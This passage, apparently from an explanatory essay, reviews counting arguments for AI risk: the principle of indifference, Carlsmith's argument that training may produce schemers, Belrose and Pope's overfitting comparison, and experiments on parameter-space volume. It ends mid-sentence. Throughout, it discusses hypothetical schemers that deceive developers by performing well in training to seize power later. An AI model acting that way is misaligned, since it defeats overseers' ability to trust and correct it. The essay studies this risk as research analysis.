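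*Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. One weakness in this kind of defence is that two claims may be impossible to compare. For example, we may be unable to say whether we have more reason to believe that a stranger owns a bicycle or that it will rain tomorrow in a town we have never heard of. If we then learn something that makes rain slightly more likely, we may still be unable to say. If the reasons had been exactly equal before, we should now have more reason to believe that it will rain.

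Even if White is right, his defence does little to help someone who counts goals. It saves the principle by making it harder to show that the evidence is equal, and we are not equally ignorant about every goal an AI could have. We know, for example, that developers train language models on human writing and reward them for being useful.

### A range instead of a single number

An observer could keep a range of probabilities instead of choosing one. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities, and Eva notes that some authors have used them to try to rescue the principle of indifference. The range would run at least from 1/8 to 1/2 for the cube factory, and at least from 9% to 91% for the agent's patience. An observer with such a wide range can't conclude that the agent probably has a use for power, or that it probably doesn't.

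A wide range can still narrow with evidence. Suppose an observer's probability that an AI is safe ranges from 1% to 99%, and the AI then passes a test that safe systems are a thousand times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. Under Bayes' rule, the range becomes 91% to 99.999%. But if the observer began with every probability between 0% and 100%, no such test could narrow the range, because some starting values would be so low that the AI would still seem dangerous after the test. So even this approach needs an initial judgement about which probabilities are too extreme to take seriously.

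In a May 2026 forum discussion of counting arguments, the post's author leaned towards this approach. A commenter objected that people's bets reveal their probabilities. The commenter thought it would be absurd to refuse a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence does not kill everyone in some separate reality and costs one cent if it does, and that accepting the bet implies a probability distribution. But the bet is worth taking at any survival probability above about one in 100 billion, so accepting it shows only that someone's whole range is above that figure. The author said they would be more willing to bet the further the odds were from even, which fits a wide range better than a single number.

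### Goals as causes or as summaries

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference, but they also consider what would follow if Huemer's restricted version were right. Belrose later described this part as "an argument in the alternative", aimed at readers who still accept some form of the principle. For those readers, the question is whether an AI's goals are basic enough for the principle to apply to them.

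Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that an AI has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The goal would then explain the behaviour, and they think Huemer's rule would allow equal probabilities over goals. They defend goal reductionism instead, the view that a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that talk of its "goal" is a way of summarising those habits. Assigning equal probabilities to the summaries would then be a mistake, like assigning them to the states of the lamp.

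One of their reasons is that a separate goal slot is inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it could not take shortcuts that suit a particular task. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts, so they don't expect gradient descent to produce a network with a separate goal slot.

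Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation. A second network, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considered vastly more plans, it would probably find ones that fool the second network, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They do not expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The second network has learned the simple features that separate safe plans from risky ones in the records, and a blackmail plan would not score especially well on those features.

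Their other example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether frogs aim at flies or at little black dots, since both aims catch the same flies. He took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner goal for selection to get right. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope think the same is true of gradient descent, and that this is much easier than instilling a precise goal.

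These are good reasons to doubt that every AI has a separate goal slot, but some systems contain goals that affect their behaviour. If a programmer reverses the scores in a chess program that searches through possible moves, the same search will look for ways to lose. The hospital system also has such an objective. Its behaviour depends partly on the plans the language model suggests, but replacing the second network would change which plan the system picks. A capable AI that plans by comparing predicted outcomes could have a goal in this causal sense, even without a separate slot for it.

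The frog's goal could matter even if it were vague. If a vastly more capable frog flooded farmland to breed flies, the flood would be a disaster for the farmers whether the frog wanted flies or black dots. The difference might matter only in situations where the two goals would lead the frog to act differently.

Belrose and Pope also point out that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. But a goal could be tied to behaviour in this way and still cause it. A thermostat's setting, for example, controls the heating, even though the setting can't change without a change in what the heating would do in some possible weather. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural definitions of goals from mechanistic ones, and sets out common challenges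 to the behavioural kind.

Even if true, goal realism may not be enough to justify counting goals. Huemer's rule applies to the most basic level we know of, and a trained AI's goal is not at that level. The goal results from the training data, the training method and the network's starting parameters, as the state of the lamp results from the draw of the marble. Developers usually set the starting parameters with a random number generator, so the probabilities at that stage are known. But training can turn an even spread of starting points into a very uneven spread of goals, and we can't know how uneven without knowing what training does.

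### Counting the weightings

In the May 2026 discussion, a commenter tried to defend counting without relying on any one weighting. The commenter argued that there are many ways to spread probability over possible minds, and that minds that value human happiness make up a large share in almost none of them. If so, it wouldn't matter that nobody knows the right weighting. The post's author replied that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objections. To say that almost all weightings make such minds rare, one needs a way of weighting the weightings, which one can't get from not knowing which weighting is right.

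The commenter also had an argument that didn't depend on counting weightings. A weighting would have to include very specific information to make it likely that an AI's goal would be to spend all its time building anime cat-girls. If someone picked a goal at random from all the bit strings that could encode one, weighted by length, the commenter would bet 999,999 to 1 against getting this one. The author doubted that any one way of encoding goals is correct, but agreed with the general point.

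Counting possible goals gives a fair reason to doubt that an AI will have a goal that takes a lot of information to specify, including exactly the values we would choose, but only if training doesn't supply that information. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader claimed that AI systems would care about something other than human values on every reasonable weighting of goals, including weightings meant to reflect what network training favours. This is a claim about which goals training tends to produce, so it needs evidence about training. Another reader asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out things developers have already achieved, such as assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training.

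The May author's example of legs shows how much a selection process can matter. Few possible intelligent animals have legs, yet evolution keeps producing them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counts of possible minds to a creationist argument that a working protein is as unlikely to form by chance as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747. That argument overlooks that evolution doesn't have to find each protein from scratch. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so a small change to one can produce the other. Gyges argues that AI developers also work from what they already have, mainly human data and earlier systems.

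Training may not favour friendliness as reliably as evolution favours legs, since a system could get high scores without being friendly. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but objects to the argument that disaster is inevitable because the space of possible minds is so large.

The commenter in the May discussion also gave the count a small role. Using numbers made up for illustration, the commenter put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 to 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. The estimate rose to about 20% for a network built from a model trained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter concluded that counting provides some information, but that "almost all the work" lies in finding out how training changes the odds.

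## The counting argument for scheming and the comparison with overfitting

A count of every goal an AI could have leaves out the effects of training. The counting argument for scheming is meant to correct this by counting only the AIs that would do well in training. Carlsmith (2023) sets out a strict version and a looser one in *Scheming AIs*, and Belrose and Pope wrote *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* largely in reply. Their main evidence is that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks.

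### Why many goals could pass through training

Carlsmith considers an AI that pursues goals and understands its own situation, including how its developers are training it. Suppose they reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is the period over which training pushes the AI to get good results. Four kinds of AI would do well:

- an AI that wants gold coins, as the developers intended
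- an AI that wants something that always goes along with the coins in training, such as round gold things when the only round gold things it has met are coins
- an AI that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips for all time, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power later.

An AI of any of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer could want almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants this over a long enough period.

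In the general argument, instrumental convergence links an AI's goal to what the AI will do once it has the chance. In the counting argument for scheming, it also explains why AIs with very different goals would behave alike in training. An AI that wants paperclips and knows nothing about training will neglect the coins and get a low reward, and gradient descent will change it. Once it understands training, it has a reason to collect coins, and so does an AI that wants staples. Suppose there are three suitable goals for non-schemers and 1,000 long-term goals that could motivate scheming. Only the three lead to high reward if the AI doesn't understand training, but all 1,003 do if it does, so selecting for high reward no longer removes any of them.

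This is meant to answer Garfinkel's point about bicycle factories. Carlsmith accepts that point against simpler counting arguments, and says that anyone who argues from a count needs a further reason to think developers won't be able to select well enough. The reason given is that schemers and non-schemers get the same reward.

He also reports a related argument from Mark Xu, another writer on AI risk, that a very capable AI will pursue many things as means and few for their own sake. So if we see an AI pursuing something, such as coins, the AI is probably pursuing it as a means.

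All of this assumes that scheming would be a good strategy, which Carlsmith doubts. The usual explanation is that good behaviour protects the AI's goal from further changes, but training might go on changing the goal anyway. The AI might also have too little chance of gaining power later, or lose too much by waiting. If scheming makes sense only for unusually ambitious goals, far fewer goals would motivate it.

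### The strict version and the hazy one

The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, is that more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so without some further argument we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer. In the example above, a schemer is 99.7% likely if all 1,003 goals are equally probable.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version. It would work if training were equally likely to produce each individual AI, or if we had no idea which individuals it favoured. But training might favour one whole kind of AI over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but he prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know what Bob likes, we may be inclined to spread our probability over the cuisines rather than the individual restaurants.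 If we likewise treat schemers and non-schemers as equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 50%, and adding a million more goals that could motivate scheming doesn't change it.

Carlsmith also points out that training could quickly overcome even a huge majority of schemer goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of possibilities. A hundred steps would cancel the majority, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. But those steps would remove schemers only if something in training selected against them. Carlsmith thinks this might happen, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how to gain power, which could make it worse at its tasks.

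Carlsmith does find the hazy counting argument persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid it. The number of goals that lead to scheming makes it more plausible but doesn't determine its probability. An AI might also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility much weight, because only a very particular goal leads to it.

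He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like someone to break it into parts that can be analysed separately. In a footnote he worries that scheming may seem likely to him mainly because the people around him take it seriously. Still, he says that something like this argument accounts for a good part of his belief in scheming and underlies most of the other arguments he finds convincing. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than human, has goals, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, realistic tasks. That estimate also takes into account his reasons for thinking that training might work against schemers.

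### The same argument about overfitting

A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope construct an argument about overfitting with the same form as the strict argument. To do well on new examples, a network has to compute a fairly specific function (a rule that gives an answer for every possible input). A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this argument we should expect gradient descent to find one that overfits.

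Before the rise of deep learning, researchers commonly believed something close to this, that a model with more parameters than training examples was bound to overfit. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which illustrates the danger with curves drawn through a set of points. Infinitely many curves pass through the whole set, and almost all are useless for predicting where a new point will fall.

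To show how large the majority can be, they take an example from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions that give one of these sums for each problem is

19,999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

One training set had 992 problems. A function that fits it must get those 992 right but can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves

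19,999⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹'⁰⁰⁸

functions, a number with more than 430 million digits. A typical one gets the right answer to one in 19,999 of the remaining problems, or about 5,000 out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope found the share that gets more than half of them right too small for standard software to calculate. A rough approximation puts it at one in 10 to the power of 185 million.

Networks can learn to add, which we would never see if gradient descent picked evenly among the functions that fit the training data. Caballero and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks at each of many training set sizes and measured how much probability the networks gave to the correct answers on new problems. The error began to fall steeply at around 415 training problems. A count of functions can't explain this, because the share of fitting functions that do well on new problems is almost equally tiny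 with 144 training problems and with 992.

The overfitting argument also implies that larger networks do worse on new examples, since they can compute more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that, with suitable training settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse.

They also cite Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, as evidence that performance in training predicts performance on rather different tests. The paper makes a slightly different comparison, between performance on new examples of the same kind as the training data and performance on examples of another kind. The correlation was strong for several sets of photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, and weaker for some artificially altered images and for tissue samples. This is good evidence that what a network learns often carries over to changed conditions,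 but none of these vision systems could have understood that someone was testing it.

### Networks that researchers spoiled on purpose

Networks might generalise simply because they can't compute the functions that overfit. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, ruled this out by training networks to fail. Alongside the ordinary training examples, they used a second set from the same source and rewarded the network for getting those wrong. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, training minimised

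(1 − β) × (average of −log p over the ordinary examples) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) over the second set).

The first part is small when the network is right about the ordinary examples, and the second is small when it is wrong about the others. The number β sets how much of each batch comes from the second set. They tried this on a simple task, sorting points in a spiral pattern into two colours, and on photographs of house numbers:

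| Task | Training | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured points | Ordinary | Perfect | 98.5% |
| Coloured points | Spoiled | Near-perfect | Below 53% |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 100% | 97.1% |
| House numbers | Spoiled | 100% | 28.2% |

Guessing would get about 50% of the coloured points right, so the spoiled networks had learned almost nothing that helped with points outside their training examples. In the house-number experiment, the ordinary and spoiled networks had the same design and starting parameters.

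Huang and colleagues also started the spoiled training from positions along the path that ordinary training had taken on the coloured points. They easily found a bad solution close to every starting position. Ordinary training had passed near all of these solutions without settling on any of them.

Their explanation is that the bad solutions take up very little room in the space of possible parameter settings, which has one dimension per parameter. A network at a good solution still fits its training examples after its parameters change a fair amount, whereas small changes spoil the fit at a bad one. When there are many dimensions, a modest difference in the width of these regions becomes an enormous difference in volume. With 270,000 parameters, a region that is 10% narrower in every direction has a volume more than 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated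 that the regions around good solutions were at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large as those around bad ones. They admit that they don't know the right way to define volume here, since one can rescale a network's parameters without changing what it does.

A later paper, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), repeated the experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original training set made the regions noticeably smaller. The paper concludes that volume is a plausible explanation for why such solutions don't appear in practice.

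Resistance to overfitting also depends on the kind of model. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network and a much simpler linear model on the same 50,000 photographs. Each had between 250,000 and 300,000 parameters, and both fitted the training examples perfectly. The network classified 92% of new photographs correctly, and the linear model 49%. When they trained another network with 13 different methods, every version generalised far better than the linear model. They infer that good generalisation comes largely from the shape of the space the methods search, and less from the choice of method.

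The experiment shows that a solution can fit the training data perfectly and lie close to the path of training, and still almost never be found by ordinary training. So the existence of many possible schemers that get high reward doesn't show that training will find one. But the explanation from volume also counts something. It counts parameter settings, so a function that many settings produce gets more weight than one that few produce. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has tried to repair the counting argument in this way. Applying this version to scheming would mean estimating how much of parameter space leads to schemers, which is much harder than counting functions.

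Gradient descent also found the spoiled networks easily once the researchers rewarded wrong answers. If developers accidentally rewarded deception, training might produce a schemer despite an inductive bias against schemers. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay considered this a more plausible route to scheming than any suggested by a counting argument.

### Whether the failure carries over

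Belrose and Pope think their comparison refutes the hazy argument too. There seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so the same reasoning would have led us to give overfitting substantial weight, but we now know that networks mostly generalise.

Carlsmith replied in a comment on the essay. He asked readers to imagine a newly trained, superintelligent model that understands the world and its own training in great detail, and that gets high reward because it is pursuing some goal. Readers only have to say what sort of goal it is. Objecting that few networks could plan a deception doesn't answer this, because the example assumes a network that could. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, made the same point. The example also assumes that the model has a goal, so the conclusion applies only if training produces AIs with goals in this sense. Belrose and Pope argue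 that it doesn't.

Carlsmith accepted that hazy reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, and thought this would have been reasonable before the evidence was in. He returned to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should think it quite likely that Bob went to a Chinese restaurant (91% if each restaurant is equally likely). The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. Counting leisure activities would have misled us, but that shouldn't make us confident that he avoided Chinese food.

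This shows that one wrong guess doesn't discredit a method meant for people who know very little. The comparison with neural networks is less convincing. Bob's taste in sport may have nothing to do with his taste in food, whereas overfitting and scheming both depend on which of the many networks that fit the training data gradient descent will find. Counting functions has also failed on a great many tasks, which is some reason to trust it less the next time.

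How much the failure of the counting argument for overfitting should weaken the one for scheming depends on why it failed. Carlsmith agreed that the evidence about overfitting could count against scheming, just as seeing Bob seek out a Mexican restaurant in another city full of Chinese ones would tell us something about where he'll have dinner. That requires naming a property that gradient descent favours and that networks which generalise have but schemers lack. Carlsmith couldn't find one in the essay. Behaving similarly on old and new data doesn't obviously qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is the usual explanation for why networks generalise, but some people argue that it favours schemers.

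In the discussion beneath the essay, its authors replied that the strict and hazy arguments differ little, since both start from a roughly even spread of probability. They added that an AI's goals result from a long chain of causes, which should make us more sceptical of assuming an even spread over those goals. That is a good reason not to treat the count as a safe default, but it doesn't identify the property Carlsmith asked for, so it gives no reason to think scheming is especially unlikely.

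### How people learned to avoid overfitting

Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because researchers had worked to solve overfitting. Early attempts to train networks presumably failed in many ways, including by overfitting, until people found methods that worked. The success of those methods doesn't show that people were wrong to expect overfitting before those methods existed. Developers do not yet have equally reliable methods against scheming, and they might not get a second attempt if a schemer were powerful enough.

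Another comment disputed Belrose and Pope's statement that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want". When a network generalises badly, its developers guess what was missing from the data, add examples and train it again. The retrained network then matches what they want partly because they have learned to predict how networks generalise.

The experiments support this objection only in part. The addition networks had a standard penalty on large parameters, but they learned without dropout, a common precaution that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. All 13 training methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison gave good results. Much of the resistance to overfitting therefore seems to come with the network's design and needs no special effort. People chose that design, but they could do so because overfitting is easy to detect.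 They set aside some examples, train the network on the rest and test it on the ones they set aside.

The forum post *ponzi schemes as a demonstration of out of distribution* explains that this check catches ordinary overfitting but can miss failures that appear only when conditions change. Examples set aside at random come from the same source as the training examples, so they can't show what happens under other conditions. Similarly, a Ponzi scheme may pay every investor on time until new money stops coming in.

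### Schemers that pass the test

A schemer would do well on examples held out from training. If its developers trained it to add, it would correctly answer problems it had never seen, because wrong answers would put its plans at risk. In Belrose and Pope's count of functions, it would belong to the tiny share that generalise. We therefore can't infer from training reaching this tiny share whether the result is an honest AI or a schemer.

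Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. After an AI passes a test,

odds that it is a schemer = earlier odds × P(a schemer passes)/P(an honest AI passes).

If both would pass 99% of the time, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An overfitted network would almost certainly fail the same test, so passing it is very strong evidence against overfitting.

A schemer does resemble an overfitted network if we consider everything it might ever do, because it behaves well in the situations that training covers and differently in others, such as when it has a real chance to seize power. But an overfitted network fails on problems much like the ones it trained on, while a schemer would misbehave only in rare situations that it recognises, and training may contain no examples of them. Evidence that networks handle new sums and photographs correctly is therefore weak evidence about how an AI would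 behave in those situations.

The comparison refutes the strict argument's general rule that if most solutions that fit the training data have some property, training will probably produce one that has it. Anyone who expected schemers only because there are more of them should give up most of that expectation. Carlsmith had already declined to rely on the rule, and his hazy argument loses some support but doesn't fail. The comparison doesn't address the claim that reward can't distinguish a schemer from an honest AI, which has no counterpart in overfitting. Several critics who found counting arguments weak still thought it was an exaggeration to say the arguments provide no evidence.

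Carlsmith also complained that the essay left out arguments about the path that training takes. One argument in his report begins with an AI that has just come to understand its training but whose goal does not yet earn the highest possible reward. Gradient descent will then favour a small change that improves its performance. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may be closer to the AI's current goal than the particular honest goal that would earn full reward.

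The spoiled networks give some reason to doubt this. Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to every point they checked, but ordinary training moved to none of them, so being nearby is not enough. However, moving to one of those solutions would not have helped in training, whereas in Carlsmith's story becoming a schemer would raise the AI's reward. Carlsmith himself questions whether gradient descent could turn an honest AI into a schemer at all, because it works by small changes and each step along the way would have to improve the reward.

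## Weighting goals by what training favours

A count of functions gives a badly wrong forecast about overfitting because training favours some functions over others. Defenders of counting can accept this and weight each goal g by T(g), the probability that a given training process yields an AI with that goal. They then need to estimate T(g). Some try to do this by counting settings of a network's parameters, while others count only the goals that fit the rewards an AI received in training.

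### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting functions doesn't work, but replied that the counting arguments he likes have always been about parameter settings. His example was a set of points along a straight line. A huge number of programs draw the same line, because one can take the shortest such program and add any amount of text that does nothing. A program that memorises the points uses up much of its length on them, which leaves less room for variation. Hubinger therefore rejects the argument that a learner will probably memorise because there is only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorise the points and do anything elsewhere.

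The same thing happens in a very small network. Suppose an alarm has two sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. The alarm multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results to a third number, the offset, and sounds if the total is above zero. The two weights and the offset can each be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 27 settings. The training examples show only that the alarm should stay silent when both sensors read 0 and when only the first reads 1. Fifteen settings fit these examples, and they produce four different rules:

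| Rule | Only the second sensor reads 1 | Both sensors read 1 | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sound | Silent | Silent | 12 |
| Sound if both read 1 | Silent | Sounds | 1 |
| Sound if only the second reads 1 | Sounds | Silent | 1 |
| Sound if the second reads 1 | Sounds | Sounds | 1 |

The probability that the alarm never sounds is 25% if each rule is equally likely, but 80% if each setting is. "Never sound" has so many settings because a negative offset keeps the alarm silent with almost any weights, while each of the other rules needs all three numbers to be exactly right.

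*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence that much larger networks behave similarly, since networks with random parameters are strongly biased towards simple functions. The patterns in real data are often simple too, so we can use a count of settings to predict that networks will generalise. But the simple rule gets the higher count whether or not it is the right one. Of the 15 settings that fit the examples, 14 would be wrong if the alarm's owner wanted it to sound whenever the second sensor read 1.

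### Simplicity and speed

In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Suppose a string of 100 random bits specifies an AI. A design that needs 40 particular bits leaves the other 60 free, so 2⁶⁰ strings produce it. Only 2⁵⁰ strings, about a thousand times fewer, produce a design that needs 50 particular bits. Counting strings therefore gives the same answer as favouring short descriptions.

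Byrnes applied this to the long list of possible goals and the short one that contains only "helpfulness". "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", but if nothing specifies the rest, the goal will be whatever the leftover bits happen to encode. If specifying helpfulness takes 20 bits, only about one string in a million has that goal.

This would be a poor forecast if training removed the strings with other goals. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't, because a sufficiently capable AI with any of those goals would scheme. He accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if one rules out scheming for other reasons, and said that scheming was far beyond the simple game-playing systems researchers had studied.

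The figure of 20 bits is also questionable. A network that predicts human writing must represent a lot about what people want, whatever its own goal is. Training might then produce a helpful AI by connecting its behaviour to something the network already represents, which could take much less information than describing helpfulness from scratch. But the network also represents many other things it could come to pursue, and the length of an English word can't settle which consideration matters more.

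Carlsmith discusses a more direct argument from simplicity: a schemer can have almost any goal, so training can give it a very simple one, whereas an honest AI needs the more complicated goal its developers intended. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" has no clear meaning here. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short names to likely things, then calling a goal simple just means calling it likely. They add that, by the same reasoning, a preference for simplicity ought to produce overfitting, because a network that overfits can do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer.

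This parallel is less convincing than their comparison with counting functions. A network that answers correctly on its training examples and gives one fixed answer everywhere else has to store which examples it trained on, so the network as a whole isn't simple. A schemer doesn't need to store its training examples, because it can work out from its goal when to behave well.

Belrose and Pope also argue that known properties of neural networks count against scheming. Deep networks act much like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Byrnes replies that the argument for scheming assumes an AI able to plan a deception. This answers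 the doubt about reasoning ability but leaves open whether such an AI is likely to deceive anyone.

Scheming also takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Some ways of weighting programs depend only on their length, while others, called speed priors, also penalise longer running times. Zack Davis, who doubted the counting argument, said he had been assuming that networks are closer to speed priors. Byrnes accepted that speed is evidence against scheming but thought the evidence might be tiny.

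The size of the penalty depends on how the weighting treats running time. Suppose a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length and with each doubling of its running time. A schemer whose specification is 20 bits shorter than an honest AI's would then have to run about a million times as long to lose its advantage. A fixed limit on computation could matter much more. One pass through a network allows only a certain number of steps, so work on deception may leave fewer for the task. This limit is looser for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can spread the work over many passes.

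### What a repaired argument would have to measure

Turner agrees that settings are a better thing to count than functions. But he points out that anyone making the repaired argument has to compare the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming with the volume that does not. Simple counting won't work because parameters vary continuously, so there are infinitely many settings of each kind. To measure the volumes, researchers would have to know how many ways a network can implement a behaviour as well as what the behaviour is. They would also have to allow for the network's symmetries. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, gives a different setting with exactly the same behaviour.

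Turner thinks anyone who could do this for future networks could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of how networks generalise. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough. He said he relies on the most realistic substitute he can reason about, such as a weighting that penalises large circuits or long running times. He also said that the formal version of the argument isn't strong evidence for scheming, and that it is useful for preventing mistakes about what to count.

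So the repair corrects the form of the argument, but the most important number is still unknown. Researchers have made progress on the easier question of whether volume predicts what training finds in cases where they can check.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

According to the volume hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of parameter space than those that generalise badly. If this is true, almost any method that fits the data should find a setting that generalises well, so good generalisation would not depend on anything special about gradient descent.

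Mingard and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training a network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then recording its answers on 100 other images. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same 100 answers, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different random starting parameters, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which works through the data a few examples at a time. For comparison, they drew a million samples from an estimate of the distribution of functions produced by choosing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training images.

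The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and the two methods' probabilities for a given function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average error was 1.9% for training and 1.6% for random draws. The paper reports similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and concludes that SGD is not the main reason networks generalise.

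These results had limits. The estimate for random draws relied on a theory of infinitely wide networks, and every task had only two possible answers. A schemer and an honest AI would also count as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 ordinary test images, so this kind of experiment can't show which of the two training is more likely to produce.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether random parameter settings generalise as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) used "guess and check", drawing parameters at random until they fit the data, and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate how much of parameter space leads to each level of performance. They found that typical settings often generalised about as well as carefully trained ones,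 or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more.

They therefore tested sizes in between. They used small networks that sorted images into ten categories and had 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either 1 or −1. Parameter settings that fit even 300 images are far too rare to find by guessing, so their program moved through parameter space by changing a few parameters at a time. It became less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. The corrections needed to even out its visits showed how common each combination was. Some runs took more than three weeks.

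For their basic network and images of handwritten digits, the accuracies on new images were:

| Training images | Typical setting that fits | SGD | Advantage of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

Across three network designs and two sets of images, SGD's advantage was 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 training images and 7 to 12 points with 600. Most of the drop came before 300 images, and in half of the cases the advantage then grew slightly. Even with 30 images, the typical setting that fits did better than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories, so it had learned something real. But SGD did much better still, so volume alone would have given a poor forecast of SGD's results.

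Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can also depend on a network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. For some of these networks, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than picking a random setting without looking at the data. Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent generalises well in these cases. But Alexander and colleagues also proved that making a linear version of the network deeper, while keeping its overall scale fixed, improves guess and check until it is perfect.

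Volume is therefore a useful predictor in some settings and a misleading one in others. These experiments and proofs all concern small or simplified networks, none of which had goals in any sense that matters to the argument about power.

### The volume around one trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a method that works on somewhat larger networks. They change a trained network's parameters in a random direction and record how far they can go before its behaviour changes noticeably. They repeat this in many directions, then estimate how likely the random number generator that sets the starting parameters is to pick a point in the region where behaviour stays roughly the same. This gives a definite weighting over parameter settings, because developers choose the generator.

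For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000, yet training found the model. Useful language models are a vanishingly small fraction of all settings, but developers train them routinely. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that friendly systems are a tiny fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence, but even within that narrower group, a small fraction matters only if training doesn't favour it. We need to know how friendly and unfriendly systems compare among the settings that training could plausibly reach.

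Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with one they had spoiled using Huang and colleagues' method. At the end of training, the region around the spoiled network was smaller. They could detect this using only training images that both networks handled equally well. They hope such methods will eventually help to detect scheming or other hidden behaviour, but they haven't tested them on a schemer. They also say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

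Their paper contains a formula that shows what the repaired counting argument leaves out. For any two regions of parameter space, A and B,

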